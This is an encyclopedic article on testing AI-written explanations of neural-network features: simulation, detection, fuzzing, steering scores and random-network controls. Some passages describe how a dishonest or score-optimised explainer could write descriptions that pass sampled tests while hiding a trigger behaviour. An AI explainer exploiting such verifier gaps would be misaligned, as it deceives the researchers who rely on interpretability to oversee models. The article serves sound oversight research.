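# Checkable explanations: accepting AI-written accounts of neural networks only when they pass independent tests

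## Explanations judged by a test instead of by their author

A checkable explanation is an account of how a neural network works that people accept only if it passes a test on the network itself, regardless of who wrote it. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a trained network as well as its answers. The field exists because developers design only the training process and almost never know what mechanisms it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms instead of the simple carries a person might use, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

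Sharkey and colleagues describe interpreting a network as taking it apart, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. Language models now make many of the guesses. Below, the target model is the network under study, the explainer is the system (usually a language model) that writes the explanation, and the verifier is the procedure that accepts, rejects or scores it.

### What there is to explain

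A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to the values in that list, and the final layer turns them into a prediction of the next token. A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally on a given input. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, two kinds of component make these additions. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Because the contributions are summed, researchers can study what any one component added.

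Describing a network one neuron at a time works badly, because a single neuron, which is one number among the activations, often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to store them as overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as a hypothesis. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers, whose strength varies from input to input. Researchers therefore work with features, which are directions or units in the activations that they each treat as one thing to describe. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a set of tools for looking inside the company's Gemma models, presents a feature as a detector that responds to one concept, so that the sentence "I like cats" activates a particular feature.

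Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for such directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, set out the version they trained on Google's Gemma 3 models. An encoder turns an activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, into strengths $f(x)$ for $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. A decoder adds up the $M$ directions in those proportions to give a copy $\hat{x}$. Training makes this quantity small:

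$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The squared distance is the error of the copy. The other term counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. McDougall and colleagues aimed for between 10 and 150 active features at a time, out of dictionaries of 16,000 to a million unlabeled entries.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers claim carries out a given task. The standard example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence, so that after A B C A B the network predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe how this works in a small two-layer model. One attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C now carries information about B. A later head, working from the most recent B, looks for that information and so attends to C. Researchers support such an account by ablation, which means removing or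 overwriting part of the computation to see what changes.

### Why models write the explanations

Every feature needs a description and every part of a circuit needs a role, and there are far too many of both for people to do by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an already old model. More capable explainers scored higher, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automated explanation to millions of features. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five models, at three places in each layer. At one minute per feature, a person would need about eight working years to get through one of its million-entry dictionaries.

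Models have also begun to do the research behind an explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 a set of circuits and the field's standard tools. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose its own experiments, read the results and repeated the process. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. A supervisor could follow a few of those investigations step by step, but hardly all of them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that generating hypotheses may not be the main bottleneck for such agents, and that their reliability also depends on how they design the validation and run the code.

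Someone who believes one of these explanations because it reads well is trusting the explainer, which is another neural network that nobody fully understands. Barez and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. A single explainer can repeat the same systematic mistake across every feature it describes, whereas human investigators make somewhat independent mistakes. Readers may trust a report too much because it looks rigorous. And if developers use the explanations to improve models that later serve as explainers, errors can lead to more errors. The survey compares six approaches to interpretability and rates the automated one low on robustness to deception.

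Having experts read a sample of the explanations is of limited help. Barez and colleagues suggest a random 5 percent as an example, which for a million features is 50,000 explanations. The bigger problem is that an expert who only reads the text can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the target model actually computes. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case in which two research groups explained the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they contradicted each other.

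### A claim, a test and a rule

The alternative is to test the explanation itself, regardless of who wrote it. The explainer has to state its claim in a fixed format that a procedure can test. The verifier then runs the test on the target model, without relying on the explainer's report of what the model did. The rule for which results count as acceptance has to be set before the test is run.

A pipeline that Barez and colleagues describe as classical has all of these. The claim is a sentence, for instance that a feature is active on Python code dealing with file input and output. A second language model sees the sentence and predicts how active the feature will be on new text. The verifier runs the target model on the same text and correlates the predictions with the real activity, and a high correlation counts as a pass. (The second language model has now joined the things one has to trust.)

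Judging an explanation by a test instead of by its author is plausible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, much of the encryption on the internet has relied on the difficulty of finding the two primes that multiply to give a 617-digit number. But if a stranger offers two numbers as the factors, any laptop can multiply them and compare the result with the original number. The check is equally reliable whether the stranger is brilliant, careless or dishonest.

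A verifier's soundness is how reliably it rejects false explanations, including those written to pass it, and its completeness is how reliably it accepts true ones. Multiplication, used as a verifier, is fully sound and complete. *FAME* (2026), which deals with formal explanations of neural networks, summarizes soundness as no false positives and completeness as no false negatives.

The terms come from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition. If the claim is true, the verifier accepts the intended prover's case with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects any prover's case with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$. The definition also requires $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$,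 which excludes a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, because its two error probabilities add up to 1.

Soundness in this sense is demanding because it must hold against any prover, so testing a verifier only with honest explainers does not establish it. Soundness can also reduce completeness. *FAME* describes verifiers that compute cautious bounds on what a network can do. If the bounds are tight enough, the verifier confirms the explanation. If they are too loose, it returns "don't know", even when the explanation is valid.

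### A score on a sample

A proposed factorisation is either right or wrong, but most tests of explanations produce a score on a sample, so false explanations can pass and true ones can fail. If the correlation for the Python description is 0.7, whether it passes depends on the chosen threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more false descriptions, but it also rejects true ones that are roughly worded.

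The choice of test inputs matters as much as the passing threshold. The test distribution is the set of inputs on which the verifier tests an explanation, together with their frequencies. A description that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of passing a test of 1,000 random inputs without a failure. If the failures occur only on inputs outside the test distribution, testing more samples from it will not reveal them.

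Hammond and Adam-Day make the same distinction for verifiers that learn from data. A verifier trained to be right on average may decide correctly at a high rate while a prover can still fool it with particular wrong answers. One can instead train it for the worst case, so that no answer is likely to fool it. They would prefer worst-case training for safety-critical systems, and note that machine learning overwhelmingly optimises average performance.

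### Three ways for an explanation to be bad

The simplest failure is an honest mistake, which tests on new inputs are good at exposing. For example, an explainer sees twenty French recipes that activate a feature and writes "French text" when the feature responds to recipes. People make such mistakes too. Published work had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42 percent of cases.

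An explanation can also be true but uninformative. Any number $N$ equals $1\times N$, so a sensible rule for factorisations requires two factors larger than 1. For a language model, the equivalent of $1\times N$ is "This feature is active on text." Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as a virtue when an explanation makes risky predictions that rule out other possibilities, and a description that fits everything makes no such predictions.

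Some empty explanations are harder to spot. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) considers a selector that picks out a piece of a picture and a classifier that must name the picture's class from that piece alone. The classes are boats and islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. The selector shows sea whenever the picture has a boat and sky whenever it has an island. The classifier is then always right, and the piece really is in the picture, but the two networks are only using sea and sky as a code, since neither distinguishes boats from islands. The paper prevents this by letting the classifier answer "don't know" and adding a hostile selector designed to cause wrong answers, for example by showing the sky from a boat picture. Completeness is how often the classifier is right with the helpful selector, and soundness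 is how often the hostile one fails to fool it. Both are rates on a test set, and what they guarantee about the information in the chosen pieces depends on how strong the hostile selector is compared with the helpful one.

An explanation can pass its test and still leave the reader with a false belief about the target model. Suppose "active on polite requests" fits 999 of every 1,000 texts that activate a feature, but the remaining text contains a phrase that switches on the behaviour a reader would want to know about. The description will still score very well. The explainer need not be scheming to produce it, because an explainer trained to get high scores may drift into such descriptions without any plan. In the factorisation example, a dishonest stranger had no advantage over a careless one because the multiplication checked the whole claim, but a dishonest explainer does have an advantage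 when the test covers only a sample of the claim.

A test that catches one of these failures may miss the others, so each test should be judged separately on how well it catches honest mistakes, empty truths and misleading accounts. The proposed tests also differ in how much passing them shows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi single out compact proofs as promising. These use an explanation to shorten the proof of a formal guarantee about a model. Most of the alternatives don't provide a guarantee.

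| Test | What the explainer claims | What the verifier computes | What a pass gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations | When a feature is active | Match between predicted and real activity on sampled text | An input score for that sample |
| Predicting effects on the output | What changing a feature does to the output | Match between the predicted and the observed change | An output score for the sampled prompts |
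| Reconstruction test | A text that describes a whole activation | Closeness of the original activation to one that a second model rebuilds from the text | A score for the text as a whole, with no verdict on single sentences |
| Causal intervention | Which parts carry out a task, and how | Change in the output after ablating or swapping parts | Causal evidence on the tested inputs |
| Planted answer | An account of a model with a mechanism that researchers built in | Match between the account and the known mechanism | A track record for the explainer |
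| Compact proof | A mechanism precise enough to shorten a proof | Whether the proof is valid, and how strong a bound it gives | A guarantee for the inputs and the property in the theorem |
| Heuristic argument | Which quantities in the network depend on each other | An estimate that presumes independence everywhere else | An estimate open to revision |

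## Scoring a description by how well it predicts activations

The oldest tests of machine-written explanations measure how well a description predicts a feature's activations. If "French recipes" accurately describes when a feature is active, someone who knows only that description should be able to tell which passages will activate it. A score for this ability is an input score because it concerns the text that goes into the target model. Finding out whether the feature affects the model's output requires a different test.

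### Simulation

OpenAI introduced the first such score for language models in May 2023, with GPT-2 as the target model and GPT-4 as both the explainer and the simulator, the second model that works from the description alone. The explainer saw passages of text together with a neuron's activation at each token, and the simulator predicted the activation at every token of other passages. If $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ the predicted one, with the tokens of all test passages pooled together, the score is their correlation:

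$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_i-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

where a bar means the average over all tokens. A perfect simulator scores 1, and one whose predictions have nothing to do with the neuron scores about 0. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them leaves $r$ unchanged, so the simulator can use any convenient scale.

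Only about one neuron in 300, or just over 1,000, got a description that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) recomputed the scores of 400 neurons and got an average of 0.16. A low score is hard to interpret because the explainer may have missed the pattern, the neuron may respond to too many unrelated things for any short description to fit, or the simulator may have misapplied a good description.

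High scores can also mislead because of how the test passages were chosen. OpenAI mixed the passages that activate the neuron most strongly with random ones, because a random sample alone would contain very little activity to predict. Chen calculated that a simulator given each passage's average activation, and predicting that average at every token, would score an average of 0.288 on the 400 neurons. That is well above GPT-4's 0.160, even though such a simulator would not distinguish between the words in a passage. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's descriptions, requiring a neuron to be active on all the texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

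### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is also expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* puts its cost at $18,700 per 100,000 features when Llama 70B predicts activations token by token, or $3,600 with a shortcut that requires access to the model's internal probabilities. The paper proposes asking a judge, again a language model, simpler questions, which brings the cost below $700. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so the judge mainly needs to predict whether it is active at all, which is a yes-or-no question.

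In detection, the judge reads the description and five short passages in shuffled order, and labels each passage 1 if it fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the right tokens are marked. In one example from the judge's instructions, the description is about the tight end position in American football. Marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches are not.

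The usual summary of the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of positives answered yes}+\text{share of negatives answered no}\big)$$

Here the positives are passages that activate the feature, and in fuzzing the marks must also be on its active tokens. All other passages are negatives. Random guessing scores 0.5. Some researchers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the judge ranks a random positive above a random negative. Chance is also 0.5 for AUC.

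The paper's tests used 100 positives and 100 negatives per feature. The median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 on both for descriptions assigned at random. Human ratings of 81 descriptions correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

A description can name the right tokens but miss the context that matters, so its fuzzing and detection scores can disagree sharply. For one feature, the description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. When the verb "is" was already marked, the judge could confirm that it was the right kind of word. Without marks, the description was nearly useless because most passages contain a verb like that.

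Scores also depend on which positives the explainer and the judge see. For one feature, an explainer that saw only the strongest activations described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. One that saw the whole range added "buff" and the television character Buffy. On positives spread evenly over ten levels of activation, the wider description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrow one 0.74. A test that used only the strongest passages would have made the narrow description seem adequate. Showing the explainer the whole range does not always help, though. For a feature about food and leftovers, an explainer that saw only the strongest passages identified the topic, and its description scored 0.89. Given the whole range, it described prepositions and articles instead, and the score was 0.54.

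### Descriptions that are too broad

Negative examples matter even more. EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explainer could easily describe it as "the word 'stop'". This description has perfect recall, because it fits every passage that activates the feature. But its precision, the share of fitting passages that activate the feature, may be very low.

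Suppose the feature is active on 0.1 percent of passages and "stop" occurs in 2 percent. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the feature and 2,000 fit the description, so its precision is 5 percent. Detection barely registers this. A judge that makes no mistakes says yes to every positive. Of the 99,900 passages that don't activate the feature, 1,900 contain "stop", so the judge wrongly says yes to 1.9 percent of random negatives, and balanced accuracy is

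$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0.981)\approx 0.99$$

With 100 random negatives, there is a 15 percent chance that none contains "stop", which gives the description a perfect score. With 50, the chance is 38 percent.

The remedy is to choose negatives that fit the description or come close to it. The right description, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", loses nothing when the negatives get harder:

| Negatives | Balanced accuracy of "the word 'stop'" | Balanced accuracy of the right description |
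|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Half random, half containing "stop" | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| All containing "stop" | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that the problem is general. They took neurons whose concept they knew, labelled random inputs as fitting the concept until the number of positive labels had doubled, and checked whether each score dropped. Balanced accuracy dropped noticeably for only 54 percent of neurons, and correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs for 60 percent. Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs dropped for 99.9 percent. The other two scores failed mainly on neurons that are rarely active, and SAEs are trained to produce rarely active features.

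The "stop" example shows why uniform sampling helps. If both the feature and the description are simply on or off for each passage, with the feature on for a share $p$ of passages and the description for a larger share $q$ that includes all of those, their correlation is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

On ordinary text, with $p=0.001$ and $q=0.02$, the formula gives 0.22. On a sample with equal numbers of positives and random negatives, with $p=0.5$ and $q\approx0.51$, it gives 0.98. The same broad description can therefore score low or high, depending on the sample.

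Judges are not reliable enough to score descriptions entirely on ordinary text, where positives are rare. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1 percent of passages and is given the right description. If 100 of 100,000 passages are positives, the judge will mark 99 of them as positive, along with 999 of the 99,900 negatives, so the right description will appear to have a precision of 9 percent. Using hard negatives avoids this problem by concentrating the judging on passages where a description is most likely to fail.

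One way to find counterexamples is to search for text that fits the description and keep the passages on which the feature is inactive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* suggests looking among passages that activate similar features. Neither method works if the corpus has no counterexample. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", in a dataset where "Tom" never appears without "Hello" before it. The description "Tom" would get a perfect score, and only newly written text could show that it is too broad. The paper also compared descriptions with regular expressions that served as the correct answer, and found that about half were practically perfect and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

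### Errors that come from the judge or the test items

A judge's mistakes lower the description's score. If a judge is wrong on one passage in ten regardless of the description, a perfect description scores 0.90, which is also what a flawed description could score with a perfect judge. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* found that smaller judges give lower scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives higher simulation scores than Llama 70B for the same descriptions. It also reports that the description of one feature, which is active on web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to decide which parts of the address the feature would be active on. Rejecting that description for its simulation score would have been a failure of completeness.

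Random errors mostly make true descriptions score worse. Mistakes that the explainer and the judge share are more worrying because they can raise a false description's score enough for it to pass. If the same model plays both roles, for example, a vague phrase may mean the same thing in both but something else to a human reader.

Part of a score may come from how the test items were built. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their descriptions and scores, has stored fuzzing tests in which each positive is 17 tokens long and usually centred on the strongest activation. The middle token is therefore almost always marked in the positives and almost never in the negatives. Chen tested a rule that ignores the description and labels an item positive whenever its middle token is marked. Over 500 features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for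 the language models that had judged the same items. The website does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on that reconstruction and scored 0.969. Chen also found that the current version of EleutherAI's software reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already seen 10 of every 50 test passages.

None of this proves that the judges exploited the pattern, and the few items that could have revealed it showed no sign that they did. With one other scoring model, Chen could not show that the flaw changes which features rank highest. Swapping descriptions between features is a good way to check whether a judge uses them at all. On new passages cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with swapped ones. The open model Llama 3.1 8B scored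 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were clearly using the descriptions. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score that a rule can get without reading the description.

### Which scores are in use

In most evaluations of SAE features, one model still writes a description and another predicts activations from it, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026). SAEBench, a common benchmark for SAEs, uses detection with GPT-4o mini as the judge. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for descriptions, reports detection and fuzzing scores with 50 positive and 50 random examples per feature. It also reports four scores from *FADE* (2025), a framework built on the view that any single score can mislead. One of the four, purity, measures whether a feature's high activations are confined to the described concept, which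 is where the description "the word 'stop'" is weak. Some researchers don't test prediction at all. For *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o read the passages that activated each feature most strongly, wrote a description and graded the feature against a rubric, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores depend on arbitrary choices. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the explainer and the wording of the description, then computed what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A share below 0.5 counts as poor. Detection was the steadiest of the four scores, with shares of 0.82 and 0.93 on two target models when only the wording changed, but its shares fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when the passages were redrawn. Fuzzing's shares were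 only 0.24 and 0.27 even for rewording, which is surprising because fuzzing had agreed best with human raters. Perhaps it generally separates good descriptions from bad ones but is too noisy to rank similar ones.

Averages over many features varied much less. On one target model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different corpora, but the ten best features in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. This is a problem for accepting or rejecting explanations one at a time, because a single feature's score is the least stable number these tests produce. Comparisons between types of SAE are also difficult, since the type accounted for at most 11 percent of the variation in any score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that these scores rarely show a statistically significant difference between SAE designs.

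*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores features without using descriptions. In its intruder test, a judge tries to pick out the one passage in a small group that doesn't activate the feature. Scores from language models and from people correlated at 0.84. The test can identify features with a recognisable theme, but it doesn't check whether a given description of that theme is right, so it can't replace a verifier.

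### The random-network control

A description that passes with a steady score, a good judge and hard negatives might still not describe anything the target model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by explaining networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so a repeated token had a different embedding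 each time.

For each version, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers and sampled 100 features per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, and the researchers note that in earlier work these scores had distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones quite well.

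A random network can do this well because it still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, and an SAE can find a direction for "papers" or "small" in those patterns. The description "the word 'papers'" is then true, and the verifier is right to accept it, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned a concept. Explainers still readily describe such features as concepts. In an untrained model, the passages that most strongly activated one feature were about tennis trainers, medical training devices and Asics running shoes, all with the word "trainers" in them, but the feature's description began with "Nouns denoting people who train others".

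Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random networks differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and those that responded to more tended to score worse. The trained model also had features that were active on many different words and still scored well, and the spread grew in later layers. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. However, the average fuzzing score does not reflect the difference in spread. Running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the target model gives a baseline for how much of the score requires no learning.

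## Scoring a description by how well it predicts effects on the output

Even a description that predicts a feature's activity perfectly may be wrong about what the feature does. A feature's effect on the output depends on how later layers respond to it, and they may not respond at all. For instance, a network could encode whether a text is about rain without using that information to predict any words.

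A feature can also promote words very different from those that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and that makes the model more likely to write about war. The combination makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". But the description "business competition" could pass a detection test and still mislead readers about what amplifying the feature would do. An output score measures how well a description predicts the effect of changing a feature on the model's output.

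### GPT-4's descriptions under intervention

Huang and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023, when they ran two tests on GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. For the observational test, which produced the high error rates mentioned earlier, they picked 300 neurons at random from the ones whose descriptions OpenAI had scored at 0.8 or higher, about 1,700 by the researchers' count. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the description.

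On average, a neuron was active on 64 percent of the words that fit its description, and the description fit 50 percent of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron with the description "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". OpenAI's scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the new results, so they didn't help to find the better descriptions within this group. But all 300 descriptions had high scores, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

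The intervention test checks whether the model uses the concept that the description names. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run it on "The year after 2000 is" and record the values of the neurons that supposedly represent years. They then rerun the 2023 prompt with those neurons set to the recorded values. If the model gets the year from these neurons, its answer should change to 2001. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing verb tenses and naming capital cities.

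Huang and colleagues replaced groups of neurons because they found no task in which a single neuron could change the answer in this way. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how closely GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept, then replaced a growing share from the top. On most tasks, this worked about as well as picking neurons at random. Neurons with descriptions about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons picked by how closely their activity followed the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons picked by activity accounted for 80 percent of the effect, which suggests that the layer did carry the concepts but GPT-4's descriptions were poor at identifying which neurons carried them.

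It is less clear whether the descriptions or the neurons themselves caused the failure. If a network spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, even a perfect description of one of them will predict almost no effect. Huang and colleagues doubted that single neurons were the right thing to describe. They also doubted that English was the right language, and preferred one with fixed meanings, such as a programming language. The description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", for example, leaves open whether a question mark should activate the neuron, and more than 30 percent of GPT-4's descriptions contained the vague phrase "related to".

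Later researchers mostly kept the descriptions in English but described SAE features instead of neurons. They also stopped building a task for each concept and instead changed a feature while the model wrote freely.

### Matching changed text to a description

Changing a feature's value while the model writes is called steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned it into a test with these steps:

1. Hold the feature at a chosen value at every token while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. Four different values give 12 texts.
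2. Do the same with two other features, picked at random.
3. Show a judge the description and the three sets of texts.
4. Accept the description if the judge picks the set that came from the feature it describes.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same design, again with two random features as distractors. A useless description passes by chance one time in three, so a single pass is weak evidence. If the judge recognises the right set for a share $s$ of descriptions and guesses for the rest, the pass rate is $s+(1-s)/3$. A pass rate of 67 percent then means only about half the descriptions helped.

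The strength of the steering has to be comparable across features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* points out that any sufficiently strong intervention is trivially easy to describe, because the model ends up producing the same few tokens whatever the prompt. The usual solution is to measure how far steering shifts the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

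$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ without steering and $q(t)$ is its probability with steering. The divergence is 0 if steering doesn't change the probabilities. Researchers adjust the steering strength for each feature until the average divergence reaches a fixed target.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* had already proposed an intervention score that needs no distractors. It takes 30 passages that activate the feature and cuts each one off at the first active token. The target model then continues each passage by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each continuation followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The score compares how probable the scorer finds the description $z$ as the end of that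 statement:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid\text{steered text})-\log p(z\mid\text{ordinary text})\big]$$

If steering raises the probability of "fruits and vegetables" from 0.001 to 0.01, that pair of texts contributes $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ to the score. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, scores were higher than for shuffled descriptions or for features from a random SAE. The random-SAE control is weaker than the one Heap and colleagues used for fuzzing, because the target model had still been trained.

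Random distractors have the same weakness as random negatives in detection. If a feature promotes holiday resorts, the description "place names" is too broad but will easily beat two unrelated features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use a score that penalises such breadth. They steer the feature and record the change in each token's logit, the raw number that the model turns into a probability. A judge marks the tokens that fit the description, and the score is

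$$S_{\text{out}}=\frac{\text{increases on fitting tokens}-\text{decreases on fitting tokens}}{\text{all increases}}$$

Suppose steering raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 3. The description "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 3)/6, or 0.33, which falls below the passing threshold of 0.5.

### Descriptions written from effects

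An explainer that sees only activating passages has to guess at a feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave their explainer, GPT-4o mini, two other kinds of evidence. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits, and lists the tokens the direction favours. This doesn't require running the model. Token change amplifies the feature on 32 short random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits move the most. They also tried showing the explainer all the evidence together, and joining the separate descriptions end to end.

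For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if average activation was higher on the first five. This test is easier to pass than detection with hard negatives. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. "Residual" features come from the running total that all layers add to, and MLP features come from the output of a single component.

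| Evidence for the description | Gemma 2, residual SAE | Gemma 2, MLP SAE | Llama 3.1, residual SAE | Llama 3.1 Instruct, MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, shown together | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
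| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The gap is clearest for the Llama neurons. Descriptions written from activating passages passed the input test 86 percent of the time but the output test only 37 percent of the time, where guessing would score 33 percent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested a method on these neurons that writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulation score. It passed the input test more often (89.8 percent), but its output score of 39 percent was within the margin of error of the simpler method's. Selecting descriptions by an input score therefore did little or nothing to improve how well they predicted effects on the output.

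Evidence about effects usually improved results on the output test. On Llama's residual features, however, vocabulary projection did worse than activating passages even on that test. Combining the evidence was the safest choice overall, which is unsurprising, since a description that mentions both causes and effects contains information relevant to both tests.

Liu and colleagues built an agent, DAFI, that writes separate descriptions of a feature's input and output and revises them for up to ten rounds. On 100 Gemma 2 features, its output descriptions averaged 66.7 percent on the researchers' score, compared with 27.8 percent for token change. But DAFI received that score as feedback and could adapt to it, while token change could not. A second judge re-marked the output descriptions from a larger run and agreed with the first on 87.1 percent of pass decisions.

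Output evidence can also help with "dead" SAE features, which no input test can score because they are never active on the dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens that these features promote or suppress, and activated 62 percent of the dead residual features they tried, but only 9 percent of the MLP ones.

### What steering can get wrong

Strong steering can put a network into states it never enters by itself, and the resulting text may reveal little about the feature's normal role. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a feature that is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over.

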